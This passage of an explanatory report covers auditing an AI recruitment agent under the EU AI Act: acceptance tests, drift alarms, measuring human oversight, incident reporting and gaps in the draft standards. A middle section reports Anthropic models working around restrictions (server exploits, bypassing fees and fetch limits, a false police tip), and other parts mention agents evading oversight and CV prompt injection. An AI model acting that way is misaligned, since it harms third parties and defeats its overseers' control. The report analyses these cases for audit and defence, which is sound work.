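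A system can fail two tasks and still pass the repetition test, because a recruiter can redo a failed booking, but it cannot pass if it breaks a limit. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements where nobody reviews an action before it takes effect, so the employer could require 20 out of 20 for interview invitations, which go out without approval. Even 100 runs without a failure only support an upper bound on the failure rate of between 3% and 14%, depending on how similar the five wordings of each task turn out to be.

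The employer should also give a skilled tester a day to adapt the hidden-instruction attacks, and count any forbidden action as a failure. The ranking criterion allows for some random variation between runs. This criterion needs the most attention because no gate checks the ranking.

The test is too small to show equal treatment of men and women. If the system shortlists 25% of men and 20% of women, the employer would need about 1,100 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test using matched CVs would need fewer cases, but the software company is better placed than the employer to run a study of that size.

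If the system fails part of the test, the employer should have the fault corrected and then retest it on new cases. Repeating a failed test until the system passes defeats the test's purpose, because a system that misdirects 1 email in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the recipients test on a single attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The employer should therefore keep a record of every attempt, including the model release, prompt, tools and settings, and an auditor should ask for the failures as well as the final pass.

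## How would anyone notice that the system has changed, or that human oversight has lapsed?

An acceptance test shows how the recruitment system behaved on the day the employer ran it. The next day, the model's supplier may switch requests to a newer release, or the recruiters may start approving drafts without opening them, and neither change produces an error message.

### What can change after approval

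Several parts of the system shape its behaviour, and different people control them.

| What changes | Example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind the interface | The supplier replaces a release but keeps its name | The exact release in each run's log, or a weekly rerun of the same old applications |
| The system prompt | A new line favours candidates without career gaps | A fingerprint of the prompt in each run, and a dated archive of the texts |
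| The tools | An update lets the calendar tool attach notes to cancellations | The current tool list, versions and access rights, compared with those at approval |
| The tool descriptions | The calendar vendor adds "use for all contact with candidates" | A fingerprint of the descriptions that the model received |
| Stored memory | A recruiter rejects three part-time applicants, and the system stores "prefers full-time" | A log of every write to memory, with the run that caused it |
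| The task mix | The employer starts hiring nurses, who send scanned certificates | Weekly counts of vacancies, languages and file types |

Changes to tool descriptions are easy to overlook. The model reads these descriptions as part of its input, so rewriting one can have the same effect as editing the prompt, even though the code and access rights stay the same. Memory is harder to control because the system writes it during ordinary work, without anyone releasing a new version. If the company keeps dated copies of the memory, an auditor can rerun a disputed ranking with the copies from before and after an entry.

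The weekly rerun does not depend on what the supplier discloses. Suppose the company ranks the same 200 old applications every Monday with the same prompt and settings. Rankings vary a little even when the system hasn't changed, so the company first needs several weeks of results from an unchanged system as a baseline. If candidates normally move by one place on average and suddenly move by four, something behind the interface has probably changed. The rerun can still miss a change that affects only applicants unlike those 200, and it cannot detect a change in the mix of tasks, because it always uses the same applications.

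### When is a change a substantial modification?

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Using the system to hire nurses changes its inputs but not the system itself. If the provider assessed the product for all recruitment, this is probably not a modification, although the company may have to update its risk estimates. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt does change the system but is unlikely to affect compliance. Replacing the model could well affect compliance, so whether it counts as a modification depends on what the company planned.

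Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the technical documentation to describe planned changes in detail, together with the means of keeping the system compliant. The company might write that it may adopt a later release from the same supplier if that release passes the original recipient and ranking tests. An auditor can check that the company wrote the plan before making the change and ran the tests before releasing the updated system. A plan consisting only of "we may update the model from time to time" would exempt every future model if taken literally, but it hardly meets the requirement for a detailed description.

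Small edits can also add up. If each of ten prompt changes moves women down the ranking by a fraction of a place, comparing each version with the previous one may reveal nothing. The company should also compare the current version with the one it originally assessed.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift means the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the provider assessed. They argue that the legal problem lies at the boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and substantial modification.

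Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and Article 12 requires logs that help identify a possible substantial modification. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in its conformity assessment cannot show that it meets either requirement, or know whether Article 43(4) requires a new assessment.

The Act accepts adaptive systems. Its definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", and Article 43(4) exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn. This is compatible with the argument, which concerns only drift that nobody can trace. If the company records the model release, prompt, tool descriptions and memory for every run, it can usually link a change in behaviour to one of them or to different inputs. The argument therefore rules out some designs, such as memory without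 a history, but not agents in general.

How far the requirement reaches also depends on what "traceable" means. Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The company may know that nurses fell in the ranking in the week the supplier replaced the model, but not why the new model ranks them lower. If the Act required that explanation, hardly any system built on a large language model could comply. It is more plausible that the company must know that the behaviour changed, when it changed and which component changed with it, which is enough to decide whether to withdraw an update or repeat the assessment.

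Drift affects the ranking far more than it affects the four limits, because ordinary software can enforce the limits whichever model is running. An authority could accept the evidence for all four limits and still find that the product does not comply, because the company cannot show that the ranking performs as it did in the assessment.

### A simple alarm

Suppose the system produces 1,000 rankings a week and recruiters normally overrule 2% of them, or 20. This number varies by chance even when nothing changes. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is:

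√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

An alarm set three standard deviations above the normal rate sounds at about 3.3%, which means 34 overruled rankings. Chance alone would trigger it about once in eight years. It is good at detecting large changes but slow to detect small ones:

| New overrule rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 5% |
| 3% | About 25% |
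| 4% | About 85% |

A change in the override rate is easier to detect when several weeks are added together. At a rate of 2.5%, recruiters would overrule an average of 200 rankings in eight weeks instead of 160, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

A single total can also hide a problem in one group. Suppose 50 of the weekly rankings are for nursing jobs, and recruiters start overruling six of them instead of one. The total rises only from 20 to 25, so the alarm does not go off. A separate count for nursing would make the change obvious.

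The alarm also depends on mistakes that recruiters can see. They may notice an unsuitable candidate ranked first, but not a good one ranked eightieth.

A more serious weakness is that the overrule rate combines two quantities. If recruiters overrule only wrong rankings, it equals the share of rankings that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong rankings that recruiters catch:

| | Wrong rankings | Share caught | Overrule rate | Wrong rankings that pass each week |
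|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
| After | 8% | 25% | 2% | 60 |

The system has become twice as bad and the recruiters half as attentive, so the overrule rate has not changed. The employer therefore needs to measure the recruiters' attention separately. It also needs an alarm that triggers when the overrule rate falls below about 0.7%, because a sudden fall may mean that the system has improved or that nobody is checking it.

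### Evidence that people are overseeing the system

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no minimum rate for detecting anomalies, and no finished standard supplies one.

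A hiring experiment suggests that the presence of a human reviewer is weak evidence of effective oversight. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with an AI's help. Recruiters given a better AI were less accurate than those given a worse one. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation. Upgrading the model can therefore make human review less effective.

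Reviewers can also adopt a system's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. A recruiter's approval is therefore poor evidence that an AI's shortlist is fair.

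Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with closer attention to the work as a whole. These users were mostly supervising work on their own projects, where they had good reason to catch mistakes, so the figures may not apply to recruiters making decisions about strangers.

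No single measure is enough for an auditor:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A recruiter approved all 2,000 drafts | The drafts may all have been correct |
| Time per approval | Nobody read a 120-word draft approved after two seconds | A draft can stay open while the recruiter makes coffee |
| Overrides | Recruiters can disagree with the system, and sometimes do | The rate mixes the system's errors with the recruiters' attention |
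| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that recruiters catch | Recruiters may miss errors of other kinds |
| Stop test | Whether a recruiter can halt the system, and how quickly | The result covers only the configuration and time of day in the test |

Seeded errors are the best way to separate the two quantities behind the overrule rate. To test attention to rankings, the employer might mix 40 deliberately wrong rankings into a month's 4,000. If recruiters catch 20 one month and 10 the next, their attention has probably fallen. But the sample is small, so catching 20 of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%. The same method works for rejection emails if the gate discards any seeded draft a recruiter approves, so that it never reaches an applicant.

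The share of seeded errors also matters. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the employer made every tenth ranking wrong, recruiters might do well in the test because errors were common, then miss real errors because they are rare.

Recruiters should know that the employer plants test errors, but not when. Approval times and detection rates for named recruiters are personal data, so data protection law applies, and a works council may have a right to be consulted. Team results are often enough to detect a lapse, though the employer may need individual results to decide who needs training.

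Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The employer can test this while several rejections are waiting out the thirty-minute hold. After a recruiter presses stop, the auditor checks that the mail server sends none of them, that the separate calendar agent has stopped too, and that no candidate has a half-finished booking. The record should show the time between the button press and the last action, and who had permission to restart the system.

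All these checks depend on a person seeing the action. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce agents that evade oversight. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to avoid a step that delays them. If the system hides a rejection in a calendar note, the recruiter cannot refuse it.

### What Anthropic's models did on real websites

Anthropic has described actions of its own models that nobody stopped in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four categories:

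- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university, and that one of the restricted sources was a state agency's database, which a model queried without paying the fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete a task works around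 a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip stating that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

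Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model may therefore have followed its instructions as written, and a record showing full compliance with them would not have revealed a problem.

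Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the delay was actually 81 days.

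The police records are valuable because they confirm Anthropic's account from outside the company. For most of the other cases, readers have only Anthropic's description. Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour. The cases therefore show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

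### Why the search took so long

Most of the cases emerged from a transcript review that Anthropic had begun in July, after more serious incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant material, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, and found that it contained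 a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic widened its review to less serious cases, such as the police tip, only after looking for severe ones. As of October, it was still reviewing lower-risk transcripts and its internal use of Claude.

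The tip was in Anthropic's logs from the start, so keeping more transcripts would not have helped. Other records could have shortened the delay:

| Record | How it could have helped |
|---|---|
| A daily list of forms, messages and payments sent to outside websites | A reviewer could have seen the police form on 19 July without reading whole transcripts |
| A rule that holds every form submission, with a log of the held calls | The tip would have waited for a person's decision |
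| A list of runs with internet access, checked against network traffic | The first scan for security incidents would have covered the missing transcripts |
| A test identifier and contact address in each submission | The police could have contacted Anthropic if anyone had opened the tip |
| A deadline for notifying affected organisations, with the time of discovery | An auditor could have asked what happened in the nine days after 28 September |

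These remedies are inferences from the reported facts. The first would probably have saved the most time, because detection took 72 of the 81 days. It would also take little work for the recruitment system, which has only a few ways to contact the outside world. Each morning, someone at the employer could check the previous day's emails and calendar notes for recipients or purposes that don't belong. At 200 emails a day, software can flag the unusual ones and a person can check a sample of the rest.

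Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo. That is a useful first test, but the developers already knew these cases. Planting new cases would give better evidence, as it does for recruiters.

### Who must tell whom?

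The police tip came from a developer's own test in the United States, not from a high-risk system on the EU market, so the AI Act would not have required a report about it. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

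The software company can detect faults that no single customer would notice. Suppose 200 employers each receive 1,000 rankings a week, and a new model raises the number each employer overrules from 20 to 21. No employer would find that unusual, but the total would rise from 4,000 to 4,200, a difference of more than three standard deviations. The company can calculate this only if its customers share their figures. Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider "where relevant" but does not prescribe weekly statistics, so the contract should require customers to report them.

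A serious incident triggers stricter duties. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking that unlawfully disadvantages women would fall under the last category, but it is less clear whether one misdirected rejection would.

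| Who | Must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident |
| Software company | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Once it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware |
| Software company | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | When it corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a product that does not comply (Article 20) |
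| Market surveillance authority | The national bodies that protect fundamental rights | After a report of a breach of fundamental rights |

The 15-day limit falls to ten days after a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. If the employer cannot reach the company, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the employer.

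None of these duties requires anyone to tell the second Anna Novak that her rejection was a mistake. Data protection law may require some disclosure if the email revealed personal data. The employer must then normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The company must investigate a serious incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes (Article 73(6)). An engineer who hurriedly rewrites the prompt could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. It is safer to stop the system and preserve the model release, prompt, tool descriptions, memory and logs before repairing anything.

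The reporting deadline does little to speed up detection, because it runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. Under a 15-day limit, Anthropic's notification nine days after discovery would have been on time, and the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. An auditor should therefore measure the two periods separately and judge the time before discovery against the monitoring plan. If the plan requires a daily check of outgoing messages and a misdirected email goes unnoticed for ten weeks, the auditor can ask for the records of about seventy checks.

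## Which technical standards exist, and what do they leave out?

If the software company's monitoring plan promises only "regular review" instead of a daily check of outgoing emails, an auditor has to look elsewhere for a criterion to judge it against. The European standards for the AI Act should supply such criteria, but CEN and CENELEC had finished only one by December 2026. That standard covers how a company organises its work, and the standards that deal most directly with the product are still drafts.

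| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adopted in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
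| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | Bias, and the quality of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |
| Unclear | Transparency and human oversight | 13, 14 | Formerly part of prEN 18229-1 |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. The enquiries that began in May 2026 have not yet led to a finished standard.

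The timetable leaves little room for delay. The iTeh Standards catalogue gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the cybersecurity draft's enquiry, but the enquiry began more than eight months later. After a standard is published, the Commission has to review it before citing it in the Official Journal, and EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard slips by another eight months and then takes as long as EN 18286, the Commission will cite it in mid-December 2027, about ten days after the high-risk rules start to apply. The logging standard has even less room for delay.

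The public drafts leave it unclear which standard will contain the rules on human oversight. The risk management draft lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that document's content part of the draft's own requirements. But the draft uses the document's old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", and prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. Until another standard covers oversight, an auditor who plants wrong rankings to test whether the recruiters notice them has no European standard to compare the result with.

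### How a draft becomes a standard

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, from risk management to conformity assessment. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies and draft the standards.

European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven officials were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

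The Commission will judge the finished texts against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of its criteria matter for audit evidence:

- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources.

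If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The wording of a standard determines what an auditor can insist on. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and an annex labelled "informative" contains no requirements. One annex maps the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. A company gets the presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements the standard covers.

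### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated this work and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

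In that reply, the Commission cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This doesn't settle the complaint, because "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant had asked for those clients' names. The Commission also acknowledged that it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

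Some evidence suggests that large companies have not simply captured the standards process. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Consumer and trade union organisations also take part, with EU funding.

The case record with the European Commission's reply shows that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness about how CEN and CENELEC develop these standards, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later.

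Standards bodies sell their texts, so a small employer may have to pay to read the standards its vendor claims to follow. The Commission accepts that a 2024 Court of Justice judgment requires it to disclose standards that form part of EU law, and it considers a standard part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. On that reasoning, anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, but not the drafts on risk management or cybersecurity.

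### What EN 18286 covers

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring their products. EN 18286 specifies what such a system must contain. The October 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' catalogue has clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. An auditor could ask for the software company's procedure for replacing the model, then check whether staff followed it the last time they replaced one.

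EN 18286 changes rather little for an auditor of a tool-using system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". A company could follow its procedures exactly and still set a lax threshold for misdirected emails, or fail to think of two brothers who share an address. Its quality management certificate would still be accurate, because what is verified is the process. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, describes the benefit more precisely in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), where it welcomes the translation of legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

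### The draft on risk management

The draft standard prEN 18228 deals more directly with the product. Several of its definitions follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under the draft, management first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The company then sets its criteria, writes a plan, analyses and evaluates the risks, controls them, and judges the remaining risks. After the sale, it collects information from the product's use and revises the analysis where necessary.

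The analysis distinguishes between hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm, which companies often conflate. In the Novak case, the hazard is that the model chooses the recipient. The risk scenario is that two applicants have the same name and the recruiter approves the draft without seeing the address. The hazardous situation arises when the rejection is about to reach the wrong woman, and the harm is that she accepts another job. An auditor can use these distinctions to see where a control acts. The thirty-minute hold can stop the hazardous situation from causing harm but leaves the hazard in place, whereas the application number removes the hazard.

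All this goes into a risk management file, which the draft defines as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. Annex IV of the Act does not specify whether a company must document individual results as well as procedures, but this file would contain both. It also includes the test plan, so an auditor would know where to look for the threshold of 1 in 4,000 and could check whether the company set it before testing.

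According to iTeh Standards' copy, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one vendor tolerates sending 1 rejection in 4,000 to the wrong person and a competitor tolerates 1 in 400. Both could conform if each reached its figure through the required process. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, both would benefit from the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of disproving compliance to the authority. The authority would then have to show why the competitor's limit, ten times the first vendor's, was too high.

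The draft restricts the competitor somewhat by requiring providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice. This works well for mature products but badly for new ones. Vendors have not sold tool-using recruitment systems for long enough to agree on a normal error rate.

Discrimination is harder still, because setting a criterion for it means weighing a right as well as counting errors. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another on the objective evidence for criteria. Both are informative, so an auditor could cite them as advice but could not record a failure to follow them as a nonconformity.

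The draft also applies only to providers. It helps them manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. The employer could use the method for its own analysis, but the draft gives it no duties and no list of records to keep.

### The draft on cybersecurity

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers indirect prompt injection, an attack that matters greatly for tool-using systems. It defines the attack as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes, and it mentions documents and web content as possible carriers. A CV with hidden text telling the system to rank the applicant first fits this definition. Once a European standard had defined such an attack, the system's vendor could not easily argue that it was unforeseeable.

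The draft gives less space to measures against prompt injection than to measures against older threats. It has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Threats to generative models share one sub-clause of less than two pages, without those headings. Some general measures against adversarial inputs may also apply to prompt injection, but the structure suggests that the committee built the standard around classification models and added language models later.

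The clause on testing is more promising. It covers red-team exercises, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and the events in a product's life that should trigger new tests. The assumptions matter because a better attacker can raise the success rate sixfold against the same model, as happened in Anthropic's coding tests. If the software company has to state whether the attacker in its tests could practise on a trial copy of the product, an auditor can judge how far to trust a low success rate.

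However, the draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. Conventional security measures for the computers and networks that support the system "remain applicable but are outside the scope". This excludes much of what enforces the recruitment system's limits, such as the password that ensures the mail server accepts email only from the approval gate, and the access right that makes the payroll software reject changes.

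The boundary is not entirely clear. Nannini and colleagues say the cybersecurity standard covers minimising an agent's privileges. The draft gives this some support, because it defines a "control" as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, and withholding payroll rights from the model does that. A sensible auditor would check the access right in any case, against a conventional security standard or the company's own policy.

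The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital elements and may cover part of what prEN 18282 leaves out. Its first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A vendor may therefore need two sets of standards to show that a single payroll block works and that hidden text cannot bypass it.

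### Testing the alleged gaps

Critics' complaints about the standards can be checked against these texts, and they hold up to different degrees.

**Evidence from deployers.** None of the ten areas in the European Commission's standardisation request concerns how an employer should document its use of a system, and EN 18286 and prEN 18228 both address providers. The checklist also favours requirements on the product over requirements on a company's competence, whereas Article 26 concerns whether the recruiters are competent. A new standard would not fully close this gap. The request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to high-risk systems that meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, so an employer that followed a standard on oversight would have good evidence but probably no presumption that it complied with Article 26.

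The provider standards can still help indirectly. The cybersecurity draft has a sub-clause on documentation for the instructions for use. If a vendor writes in those instructions that the system's account must have no payroll rights, the employer's auditor has a specific criterion to check.

The risk management draft explicitly leaves out accepted levels of risk. The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and it has a sub-clause headed "Acceptance criteria". But that sub-clause shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for limits on each type of attack.

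The logging drafts do not prescribe a **common trace format** for tool calls, and the quality management draft allows documented information "in any format and media". Two vendors could each keep complete records, yet no single audit program could read both sets. This slows an auditor down but does not make verification impossible. It matters most when a run passes through several companies' systems.

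The risk management draft requires a test plan, monitoring of the tests and a report. Its terms come from general software testing, and its headings and definitions do not mention runs, tool calls or repeated attempts. A company could therefore report a single successful attempt at each of 100 tasks, although agents often fail a task they completed on the previous attempt. The forthcoming standard on accuracy and robustness could add rules on these points, and should do so to meet the Commission's criterion that tests be reproducible.

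**Chains of suppliers.** The criticism goes too far here, because the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a clause of about two pages on the supply chain. A company that follows the standard therefore has to manage its suppliers in some way. But the draft has no rule that binds the suppliers themselves. If the software company's model supplier refuses to announce updates, the standard gives the company a reason to look for another supplier but does not oblige the existing one to cooperate. The drafts' headings also don't cover one agent passing a task to another, as the recruitment system does with the separate calendar agent.

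### What other frameworks add

Several documents from outside the European series cover parts of these gaps.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so the employer could adopt it. Its controls include impact assessments, event logs and the allocation of responsibilities between customers and suppliers. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. Together, the two standards can show that a qualified auditor examined how the employer governs its AI, but not that the recruitment system requested approval before sending a particular email.

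In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for agents, which includes work on identifying agents and authorising their actions. This could eventually help with log entries that record an action but not the authority behind it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) is closer to the recruitment system's everyday problems. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and test whether the agent calls its tools correctly and follows policy. The University of California, Berkeley's February 2026 profile, which adapts NIST's general framework to agents, is more useful for building the hazard list because it covers risks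 that grow with autonomy, such as agents that evade oversight or interact with each other in unexpected ways.

An employer can make any of these an audit criterion by writing it into a contract. But none gives a presumption of conformity, which requires a European standardisation body to adopt a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission to cite it. Guidance from Singapore or Berkeley has gone through neither step.

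Among existing international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 came closest to fitting Article 17. European bodies may adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers to build on them where it can. However, the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to its own objectives along with effects on other people, whereas the Act addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, an employer might reasonably accept a small risk of being sued by a job applicant, but the applicant has not agreed to the risk of losing the job. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table mapping it to ISO/IEC 42001, so a vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse many of its procedures.

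### Are process standards enough?

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, expects the European standards to fall short on agents. The drafts give some support for this view, since they cover models and data in much more detail than actions. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before most companies had used a system that could call tools. A vendor could follow every section of the drafts and still overlook what happens when a system uses a search result to write an email.

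Nannini and colleagues hold that the Act covers agents in principle. This is compatible with the previous position, which concerns the standards rather than the law. Article 9 requires the vendor to analyse the combination of search and email whether or not a standard mentions it. The draft risk management standard also allows for this analysis, since its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other systems. But the vendor has no text that specifies how thorough the analysis must be.

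Defenders of process standards argue that no committee could fix acceptable risk levels in advance, because they depend on how a system is used. One misdirected message in 4,000 may be tolerable for interview reminders but not for instructions about medicine. Their best precedent is the medical device standard ISO 14971, which also sets no acceptable risk levels. The EU has cited its European version as a harmonised standard for devices ranging from simple instruments to implants.

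ISO 14971 is a weaker precedent than it looks, because medical devices also have other safeguards. More specific standards set limits for particular products, such as how much electric current may leak from a device into a patient, and a notified body reviews the riskier devices before sale. Recruitment systems have no product-specific standard and their vendors assess their own compliance, so they depend more on the process standard than medical devices do.

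Standards could specify how to measure errors even if, as the defenders rightly argue, they should not set acceptable error rates. A standard could define a misdirected rejection as one that reaches anyone other than the person the recruiter rejected. It could also specify which fields a trace must contain and require vendors to report the number of independent tests, the number of errors and the resulting upper bound on the error rate. None of this requires deciding whether society should tolerate 1 error in 4,000 or 1 in 40,000. The vendor would still choose its criterion, but an auditor could compare it with a competitor's and check whether the tests supported it.

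### If the standards fail

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" itself if CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline, or if their standards do not meet the request or do not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications also gets a presumption of conformity, while one that does not must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

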